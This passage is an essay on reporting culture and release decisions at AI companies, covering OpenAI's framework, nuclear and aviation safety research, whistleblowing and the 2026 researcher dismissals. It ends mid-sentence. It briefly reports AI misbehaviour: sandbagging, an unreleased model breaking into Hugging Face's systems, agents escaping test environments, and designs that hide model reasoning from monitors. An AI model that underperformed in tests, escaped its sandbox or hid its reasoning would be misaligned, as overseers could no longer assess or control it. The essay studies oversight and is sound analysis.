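# Reporting Cultures and Safety-Critical Decisions in AI Companies

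## What a reporting culture is and how AI companies decide to release a model

An organisation has a reporting culture when its people readily report errors, near misses and concerns, including their own mistakes. Researchers developed the idea in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where serious accidents are rare and the people closest to the equipment are often the first to notice the signs of one. Similarly, staff at companies that build advanced AI models test a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. What they notice and choose to mention informs the release decision, meaning whether to make the model available, inside the company or to the public, and on what conditions.

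Suppose an evaluator at such a company is reading the logs of a hacking test four days before a launch. The model scored well below the level at which the company would have to add safeguards. But in about a fifth of the runs it stopped early, each time just after one of its tools timed out. If the tool is broken, the model can probably do more than its score suggests. The pattern may also be unimportant, like most of the many small oddities in such logs. Rerunning the test properly would take three days.

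### The path to a release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published enough about its procedure for an outsider to trace how it would handle the evaluator's doubt. The main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Other developers have their own frameworks, and they borrow from one another. OpenAI notes that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those of its rival Anthropic, and that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

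OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model trains in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without live internet access. OpenAI relies on sandboxing and monitoring at this stage because it is least sure of how the model will behave. Even this early, someone has to judge which odd behaviour to investigate further.

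The next step is to test the model's capabilities. OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still under development. The thresholds are meant to address harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but they contain many terms that a person has to interpret because no test score can settle their meaning. For example, a model can count as High in cybersecurity if it automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". In biology, the threshold depends on whether the model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

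The evaluator's case raises a different problem, because the score itself may be too low. OpenAI has a rule for something similar. If a model may be sandbagging (performing worse in a test than it would in real use), staff should find a way around this or assume a cautious upper bound on its ability. But the rule only helps if somebody suspects a problem. OpenAI also wants evaluations that keep up with frequent releases, with deeper studies only from time to time. That is understandable, but it presumably leaves fewer people reading logs, and the time-outs appear only in the logs.

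According to OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, next reviews the reports on capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. This is probably the step where the evaluator's doubt is most likely to be lost, because a few paragraphs have to summarize hundreds of runs, and whoever writes them decides whether to mention the time-outs. If the panel never hears about the time-outs, even careful members can't take them into account.

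Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the panel's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This arrangement doesn't settle who can actually stop a release. In its November 2026 post, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the panel and overseen by the committee, which leaves open how many actually are. Executives also weigh factors that evaluators don't measure. Fortune (2025) reported that the framework's 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk.

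The company publishes a safety report, called the system card, when it releases the model. OpenAI promises to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier model. The law now also addresses safety reporting, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside readers will learn of the time-outs only if every earlier summary mentioned them.

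The procedure is changing. In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported OpenAI's statement that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. By November, OpenAI had added safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

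### Where the term safety culture comes from

More reviews give the evaluator more chances to raise the matter, but they do not make the evaluator more likely to do so. The habits that do are called "safety culture", a term coined by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in its first report on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Many people then used the term without agreeing on its meaning, so INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues get, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance". More generally, safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other aims.

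INSAG saw two components in safety culture, the framework that management builds and the way staff respond to it. It expected readers of its list of good practices to object, "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves.

The group's understanding of Chernobyl also changed. In 1986 it had relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. By the time the IAEA published INSAG's reassessment in 1992, a different account had emerged. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had a reactor of the same type, had discovered that inserting the control rods, which was meant to shut the reactor down, could increase its power under some conditions. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said that design changes would follow. He made none, and nobody added the precautions he recommended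 to the operating instructions. The view that the dangerous conditions would never occur was apparently widespread. Almost exactly those conditions occurred at Chernobyl, and INSAG judged that the rods had probably contributed decisively to the explosion. It now attributed the accident to a deficient safety culture among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

People had reported this hazard, and their report had reached the right organisations. An account of reporting culture therefore has to cover both whether people report hazards and how the recipients respond.

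### Informed culture and the handling of bad news

Where accidents are very rare, managers have too few of them to learn from. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, took this as the central practical problem. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, thought that such an organisation needs an informed culture, one in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of everything that determines its safety. They can get that knowledge only by collecting what he called "free lessons", the incidents and near misses that did no great damage. (A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.)

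*Safety Culture* (2024), by a National Academies committee on American aviation, describes four parts of an informed culture. In a reporting culture, people feel free, even obliged, to speak up, including about their own mistakes. That depends on a just culture, in which people agree on a line between honest error, which is not punished, and recklessness or sabotage, which is. Reason (2000) considered agreeing on this line an essential early step, since few people will admit a mistake if they cannot predict what will happen to them. In a learning culture, people use the reports to make better decisions. In a flexible culture, they change procedures that help cause errors. Reason saw the informed culture as the aim of the other four, though some writers list it as a fifth part.

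Reason also argued that culture matters most in organisations with many safeguards. Several layers of protection stop most single failures, but they also make gaps harder to notice, because a gap in one layer does no visible harm while the others hold, and no one person can see all the layers. Reason concluded that only something as widespread as culture could leave gaps uncorrected in every layer at once. All organisations have gaps they do not know about, so he thought the important difference between them was how they deal with the gaps they do know about. The argument applies fairly directly to OpenAI, which describes its own protection as "defense in depth", with sandboxing, monitoring and alignment each covering for the others. An evaluator who knows that a test is faulty and does not report it leaves a known gap uncorrected.

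Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, classified organisations by how they handle information, especially unwelcome information. *The case for change*, a paper on the wellbeing of aviation workers, summarises his scheme as one in which pathological organisations hide information, bureaucratic ones restrain it and generative ones value it. DORA, a research programme on software teams, reproduces a table by Westrum in which pathological organisations punish messengers and bureaucratic ones neglect them.

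Westrum's three types of organisation respond differently when an evaluator reports that a testing tool has failed. At a pathological company, the launch manager first asks the evaluator who else has seen the logs. At a bureaucratic company, the evaluator fills in the correct form, learns that tool failures belong to the infrastructure team, and gets an answer nine days later, after the model has been released. At a generative company, someone fixes the tool, reruns the test, and warns other teams using the tool that their results may be wrong too. These types may be too simple. Westrum supported them largely with case studies, systematic tests have given mixed results, and two departments of one company can belong to different types.

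### Three virtues as behaviour

Humility, collaboration and self-reflection are hard to check. INSAG had the same problem with "dedication" and "safety thinking", and solved it by looking for the visible acts that such attitudes should produce.

Humility, in this sense, is acting on the possibility that one's own safety judgement is wrong. Outsiders can look for it in burdensome precautions that a company takes before the facts are in, since a modest tone is no evidence of it. In August 2026 OpenAI found an upcoming model, Astra, strong enough in early tests that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had not classified the model as Critical, but it paused the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security requirements and planned to have government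 agencies and independent organisations test the model before deployment. These facts come from OpenAI, and the pause was narrower than its 2025 framework prescribes for a Critical model, which is a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Even so, OpenAI held up some of its own work because of a risk it had not confirmed.

Collaboration means passing safety information across teams and ranks. Chernobyl is again a counterexample. A reactor of the same type had an accident at Leningrad in 1975, but the IAEA found that the Chernobyl operators did not know what had caused it, because the operating organisations did not exchange such information. In an AI company, one could check whether the evaluator's caveat appears in the papers that the executives read, and whether the evaluator hears what they did about it. One of the IAEA traits that the National Academies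 reproduce is that employees learn what was done about their concerns.

Self-reflection means examining one's own failures and changing practice in response, and the change in practice is the part to check. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that the incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and that it had since restructured its research systems and extended its monitoring. These changes are specific enough that an auditor with access could check whether OpenAI made them.

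### What culture is not

Safety climate is what employees say in surveys about the priority their organisation gives to safety. It is only a measurable sign of the culture. The National Academies warn that a survey captures only the surface of a culture at one moment. The people who answer may also not be typical of the staff. In a 2023 survey of the US Federal Aviation Administration's safety office, 37 per cent of the staff replied.

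A reporting culture is also different from rules and formal structure. The committee draws on the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who distinguished an organisation's visible artefacts and stated values from the shared assumptions beneath them, which members take so much for granted that they can hardly describe them. A safety framework is a stated value, and an advisory panel is part of the visible structure. The shared assumptions show when the logs give a reason to delay a launch and everyone in the room already knows whether the date will move. Reason gave an example from the Victorian navy, where officers won promotion for how shiny their ships were. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water, though the doors would still have passed on any inspection sheet.

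Reason still thought structure was useful. He held that adults rarely change their beliefs because someone argues with them, but that a new way of working can lead to new beliefs if the organisation insists on it. For example, if a company makes every evaluator list unexplained results, its evaluators may in time come to expect that someone will read the list.

### Four kinds of report

"Speaking up" covers at least four acts. An error report concerns something the reporter or a colleague did wrong, for example that the evaluator configured the tool badly and the scores are unreliable. A near-miss report describes harm that almost happened, for example that the company was about to release a version without its safeguards when a colleague noticed minutes before launch. Both kinds of report involve an event to investigate, and a just culture gives the reporter some protection.

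A concern about a future decision is harder to handle than an admitted mistake. The evaluator thinks the launch should wait for a new test. Nothing has gone wrong yet, perhaps nobody has made a mistake, and the evaluator may be wrong about the model. Listening would certainly delay the launch by three days, but it might not prevent any harm. Protecting people who admit mistakes does little for the evaluator, who has no mistake to admit and wants the managers to change their minds.

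If a manager tells an evaluator to leave failed runs out of a report, the evaluator can hardly take an allegation of wrongdoing to that manager. The evaluator needs either an internal channel, which is a company's own route for reporting concerns outside the ordinary line of management, or protection for taking the allegation outside the company. Using either route is whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation.

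The same logs can lead to several of these situations in one week. On Monday, the time-outs look like the evaluator's own error. By Tuesday, the evaluator has learned that the tool was faulty all along and is arguing for a delay. On Thursday, if the runs have disappeared from the summary without explanation, the evaluator has to decide whether to accuse a colleague.

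## Why employees report a concern or stay silent

An evaluator who suspects that a testing tool is faulty can say so in a meeting in about a minute. Whether they do depends on how likely the suspicion is to be right, how likely anyone is to act on it, and what consequences they expect for raising it. Suppose the evaluator sees a one in five chance that the tool's time-outs are hiding a dangerous ability, and an even chance that the managers would delay the launch to find out. Speaking up then has a one in ten chance of preventing a bad release, which is easily worth an awkward meeting.

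If everyone at a company knows that launch dates never move, an evaluator who reports a concern has no chance of changing anything, so even mild awkwardness is enough to keep them silent. Promising this evaluator protection from punishment would achieve nothing, because they aren't afraid. At another company, the evaluator might be sure that managers would rerun the test, but also that they would hold the missed launch against the evaluator when deciding bonuses. This evaluator does need protection, and hearing how promptly the company acted on earlier reports would not help much. Because fear and futility both lead to silence, a manager who sees only the silence may well address the wrong cause.

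Employees are less likely to report a concern when they doubt it themselves. An evaluator who may be wrong expects reporting to do less good, and a false alarm that delays a launch is more embarrassing than a true one. An easy way to check the concern helps, such as a colleague who knows the evaluation tool or permission to repeat ten of the runs before telling anyone senior.

Few people do these calculations, and many speak up simply because they think they should. But the calculations help identify which cause of silence a study has measured.

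### Safety within a team

The best-known research is about fear. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members will not be humiliated or punished for asking questions, admitting errors or disagreeing. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) gave researchers a way to measure it. Amy Edmondson, who had earlier studied drug errors in hospitals, examined 51 work teams in one manufacturing company. She measured each team's psychological safety, confidence in its own abilities, performance and "learning behaviour", which includes asking for feedback and discussing mistakes.

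Teams that felt psychologically safer showed more learning behaviour. A team's belief that it was good at its job made no separate difference once Edmondson took psychological safety into account, so it did not explain the team's willingness to talk about errors. The psychologically safer teams seem to have performed better because they learned more, since learning behaviour statistically accounted for the link between psychological safety and performance.

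The study can't establish that feeling safe causes people to speak up. A team might feel safer because it once handled a mistake well, or a good manager might produce both the feeling and the behaviour. Psychological safety is also different from getting on well. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, a summary of the paper, points out that a close-knit team can suppress disagreement until it falls into groupthink. If the members of an evaluation team are all friends and have worked towards the same launch for months, any one of them may find it hard to ask for three more days.

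Rank also affects whether people feel safe raising concerns. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, studied 23 neonatal intensive care units, where doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists care for the same newborns. People in the higher-status professions felt safer speaking up. The gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated other people's contributions through their words and deeds, which the paper calls leader inclusiveness. Staff in units with more inclusive leaders also felt safer overall and took a more active part in improving care.

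The idea is appealing because managers can act on it. A launch manager, for example, can ask the most junior evaluator what looked odd in the logs and wait for the answer. However, the units were all already taking part in quality improvement projects, and the researchers surveyed them without assigning leaders to behave differently. The evidence from such settings is also thinner than the idea's popularity suggests. Laurie Weingart, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the university's description of a later survey of 12 intensive care units that very little data existed on how psychological safety affects intensive care.

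Research on humble leaders has a similar weakness. Management researchers usually count leaders as humble if they admit their limits, credit other people's strengths and are willing to learn. They mostly measure this by asking subordinates, and often ask the same subordinates whether they speak up. Someone who likes the boss may give generous answers to both questions. With a few exceptions, these studies therefore show only correlation. In a field experiment, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) randomly assigned some managers to tell their teams about criticism they had received. Those teams felt safer a year later. Managers who only asked for feedback had no such lasting effect, perhaps because asking is at least slightly easier than repeating criticism of oneself.

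None of this work does much to address employees' sense that reporting is futile. Members of an evaluation team can be comfortable discussing the time-outs with each other and still expect the people who decide on the release to ignore their concerns.

### Rules people bring to work

Even a kind manager may not hear about the time-outs. Detert and Edmondson (2011) used interviews and surveys to identify five "implicit voice theories", or unspoken rules about when it is safe to challenge someone higher up. People assume that the boss is attached to the current way of doing things and will take a suggestion as criticism. They think they need solid data or a ready solution before they speak, and that they should not go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also expect speaking up to damage their careers.

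People can learn these rules about speaking up from parents, teachers and former employers, before they meet their current boss. Detert and Edmondson found that the rules helped to explain silence even after they accounted for the current workplace. This helps explain why managers often complain that employees don't bring them concerns even though they are welcome to.

The demand for solid data is probably the most harmful of the five rules in AI testing. The evaluator has only a pattern and a guess about a tool, and anyone who waits for proof before speaking may not have it until after the launch. A manager could counter this rule with little effort by asking for unexplained results as well as findings, so that the evaluator can report a pattern without committing to an explanation.

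### What thirty whistleblowers feared

Team surveys mostly concern everyday remarks. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) gives a more detailed record of people who reported something serious. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent 90 to 180 minutes researching each of most of them. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

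In the cases Beri and Baker studied, the typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties with a decent position at a large organisation. At least 90 per cent were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. A third or more also had a grudge, and about a quarter had some financial motive, though rewards were rarely on offer. Because whistleblowers have an incentive to describe their motives as noble, Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts of each case.

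They also recorded what each person had had to overcome, and they coded fear of retaliation separately from doubt that anyone would act.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Little trust that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

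On these figures, futility was about as common as fear of retaliation, but so many cases were unclear that either could have been much more common. The fear was reasonable. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had gone outside. They may have tried the people nearest to the problem, seen nothing happen, and looked for someone more independent. But a list of famous whistleblowers leaves out employees whose managers fixed a problem as soon as they mentioned it, so the sample probably makes internal reporting look less effective than it is.

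The sample also leaves out people who never reported anything. At least 43 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers had feared retaliation, but we can't tell whether fear keeps people quiet without knowing how many of those who stayed silent feared it too. If 90 per cent did, fear probably silences many people, but if only 43 per cent did, it made no apparent difference. Beri and Baker looked for information on colleagues who had known and kept quiet to help fill this gap, but they found too little to publish as data.

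At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers in the sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, but the evaluator doesn't know whether there is a problem, let alone who is to blame. Beri and Baker recognise that breaches of AI rules may be hard to identify, and suggest that a government whistleblower office should include advisers who can help people work out whether they have reasonable grounds.

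They also give an example of how people could still think reporting is futile despite strong legal protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards tips about financial wrongdoing, received about 24,980 of them in fiscal year 2024, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift through them. Someone who felt safe reporting might still wonder whether anyone would read the tip.

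### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies can discourage people from speaking even after they have left. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Within about a week, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the promise, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

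The agreement applied to departing employees, but it probably also affected those who stayed, since they heard less about why their colleagues had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign it, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people inside the company who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also thought that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is one person's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

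Withdrawing the terms removed a deterrent to speaking out, but it could not make anyone believe those who spoke. When current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter about AI risk soon afterwards, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that sceptics would see yet another dire warning without compelling evidence. The evidence that might persuade sceptics is often confidential, so insiders who are free to criticise their employer in general terms may still be unable to prove specific claims.

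### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang for mishandling sensitive information. All three worked on safety and had spoken publicly about the dangers of AI. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak had posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

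Balesni and Korbak had also raised concerns inside OpenAI, with some success. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. Balesni wanted companies to avoid new designs that would hide a model's written reasoning from the people monitoring it, and says he took a proposal to colleagues, a board member and a senior executive. Korbak says he warned that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get too little access when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put him on the team working with METR. Until September, then, neither man had much reason to think that speaking up was dangerous or pointless.

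On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published details about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who was helping METR with its inquiry. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak, which Greenblatt denies. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

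OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. It told NPR that they had broken the policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information. Korbak wrote that he had received no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she had recently opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

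Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) found no report of an outside review of either account. Companies often have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and OpenAI has good reasons to guard its secrets. Later that month, US prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The dismissals don't prove retaliation, because their timing also fits an ordinary leak inquiry after an unusually damaging leak.

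But whether other employees speak up depends on what they think happened, and they have little information. They know that the use of Signal was unapproved, but OpenAI says this was not the only reason for the firings, so they do not know what other conduct to avoid. James Reason's point about unpredictable punishment applies here even if OpenAI was entirely right. Careful employees may stop talking to outside evaluators, even about things they are allowed to discuss. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to evaluators, and afraid to raise safety concerns at all. He is a party to the dispute and the colleagues are anonymous, so this is weak evidence of how far the fear has spread. Still, he has asked for clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, and these would be useful whichever account is true.

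### Warnings that seem to go nowhere

The evidence that raising concerns was futile at OpenAI is older. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which carries a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had begun raising security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022 and had taken them to top leaders and the board. In 2023, for example, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. Some employees left such conversations thinking management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

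The report suggests how silence might begin, since employees who see a colleague warn the board without result have less reason to raise concerns themselves. It is not direct evidence of silence, because the employees it describes did speak up. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* reports that staff had also warned executives about security and monitoring before agents escaped their test environments in 2026.

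OpenAI disputes that it failed to act, saying it invests heavily in security, has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. The Indian Express also reports, citing one source, that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026. That was a large change, but it came years after the first warnings and a month after the Hugging Face break-in. Employees could reasonably conclude that the break-in prompted it and their warnings did not. If the warnings did contribute, telling the people who gave them would be an easy way to reduce the sense of futility.

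Some people stay quiet because they are too busy. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in autumn 2026. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. An evaluator with a report to finish and four days until launch may run out of time before deciding whether to raise the time-outs.

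Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more pressure on AI companies, is more optimistic about speaking up. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that objections from staff have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He says that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies worry about losing talented employees who decide they work for the bad guys. If he is right, some employees underestimate their influence. His argument is strongest for senior researchers who could easily get a job at a rival and for objections that many colleagues share, and weaker for a junior evaluator with an odd result that nobody else has seen.

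### How common silence is

Nobody knows how often staff at AI companies keep concerns to themselves. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82 per cent of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent fear of losing equity.

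This is weak evidence. Movchan is a marketing agency, and a percentage of "AI workers" means little unless we know who they were and how the agency found them. The term could cover both an engineer at a small chatbot firm and someone who tests frontier models. The question was also very broad, covering concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. One occasion was enough, so the 82 per cent would include someone who once let an exaggerated product claim pass. But the question covered only silence that felt risky, which left out people who kept quiet because they expected nothing to change.

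Employees who stay silent in meetings may still raise concerns elsewhere. In July 2026, over a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development, NPR reported. Signing a letter about the whole industry with a thousand others is much safer than telling one's own manager that a launch should be delayed.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Many of the employees it had interviewed by mid-2025 did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing. One felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. Another did not expect to be fired for using it, but did expect subtler, indirect consequences. Interviews can uncover reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't establish how common each reason is.

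A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University may do better. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, so it could help to distinguish employees who stay silent out of fear from those who think speaking up would be futile. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by recruiting through verified routes and asking questions that only an insider should be able to answer. The people most afraid of their employer may still not take part. AIWI promises on the survey page to collect no metadata, but says in the section on checking respondents that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee might notice the inconsistency. AIWI was still recruiting in June 2026.

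## How a reporting system turns near misses into knowledge

Even a reported concern can go to waste if it stays inside one company. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and flew into the mountain, killing everyone on board.

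NASA (2026) tells this story in an anniversary issue of the newsletter of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the system in response to the crash, and NASA has run it since April 1976. Other industries, including railways, health care and firefighting, have copied it.

### One report, from the pilot to the airport

Suppose a pilot taxiing at Los Angeles in heavy rain nearly turns onto a closed stretch of pavement because the painted X that marks it is hard to see. The pilot stops in time and that evening describes the event on an online form. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details.

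According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. Most of the analysts have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics. They sort the report by subject and urgency, and combine it with any others about the same event. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the pilot. NASA then returns the identification strip to the pilot as a receipt, keeps no copy, and removes anything else that could identify the people involved.

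Analysts record a rough category for every report but study only some in detail. They code the ones they study with a fixed set of terms, so a researcher can later find, for example, all the cases in which rain hid a marking. After a final check, the coded version goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original.

If a hazard needs attention sooner, the analysts send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. The Los Angeles pilot is invented, but NASA did send the airport an alert about its taxiway markings and signs in 2023. A representative replied that the area met the standards, but that the airport would enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year concerned two charts that showed opposite directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and the FAA promised to correct them. NASA could not have ordered either change.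 Its *Program Outputs* explains that the system has "no direct operational authority" and depends on other organisations to act.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics.

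NASA has sent over 8,150 alerts in fifty years, about one for every 280 reports, so most reports matter only as part of a pattern. NASA says reports contributed considerably to a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. It also accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, so the case for the system rests on changes like the 1981 rule rather than on a measured fall in crashes.

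### Why the regulator does not receive the reports

The FAA helps to pay for ASRS, but NASA runs it. The FAA recognised at the start that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. If the FAA ran it, pilots who had broken a rule would have to describe the mistake to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA knows about aviation and has no power to punish pilots. It also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

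In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them in enforcement, except for those about accidents and crimes. It may still hear of the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller, and may find that the pilot broke a rule. Even then, it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the past five years, and the pilot can show, with the strip NASA returns, that they sent the report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

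This immunity does not cover accidents, crimes, or events that show the pilot was unqualified. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. The immunity also applies only to FAA penalties, so it does not stop an airline that learns of the mistake from disciplining its pilot.

NASA (2021) says that ASRS is not a whistleblowing system. Its analysts remove the names of people and companies, which leaves a report useful for finding hazards but nearly useless for holding anyone to account. A similar system for AI would suit the evaluator with the faulty testing tool, but it would do little for the evaluator whose manager had removed the failed runs from a summary.

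### Deciding which mistakes are honest

To protect people who make honest mistakes, an organisation has to decide which mistakes were honest. James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which the organisation considers whether a colleague with similar training, in the same situation and knowing only what the person knew at the time, would have done the same. If the colleague probably would have, punishing the person achieves little, because the next person in that situation will make the same mistake.

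Suppose the evaluator caused the time-outs by setting a limit of 30, thinking the tool counted in minutes rather than seconds. If the team gives the same instructions to five colleagues and three make the same error, the team should rewrite the instructions. If all five get it right, the evaluator may need training, but that is still no reason to think the mistake was reckless. It would be different if the evaluator had deleted the failed runs to protect the launch date, since most colleagues presumably wouldn't do that.

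The substitution test works less well when a bad habit is common. If the whole team skips a check on the night before a launch, any colleague would have skipped it too. It would be unfair to punish one person for this, but a manager who only excuses that person will leave the habit in place. The FAA's waiver excludes every deliberate violation, so a mechanic who knowingly skips a step that the whole shift skips might pass the substitution test and still lose the waiver.

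Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has written a book on just culture, objects that how recklessness is defined matters less than who defines it. Whoever decides what counts as reckless has power over everyone who might report. With ASRS, NASA protects the report, but the FAA still decides whether the violation was inadvertent. Many US airlines share this kind of decision through Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews staff reports.

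The objection applies strongly to AI companies, where managers usually decide alone. For example, OpenAI itself judged that the three safety researchers it dismissed had broken its policies, and their colleagues could not check its reasoning. A joint committee could help without handling every personnel matter. If evaluators knew that respected colleagues would help judge an honest mistake, they could probably predict the outcome more easily.

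### Why the number of reports misleads

Managers often use the number of reports as a measure of safety. But the number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. Suppose two evaluation teams have these tool failures in a year:

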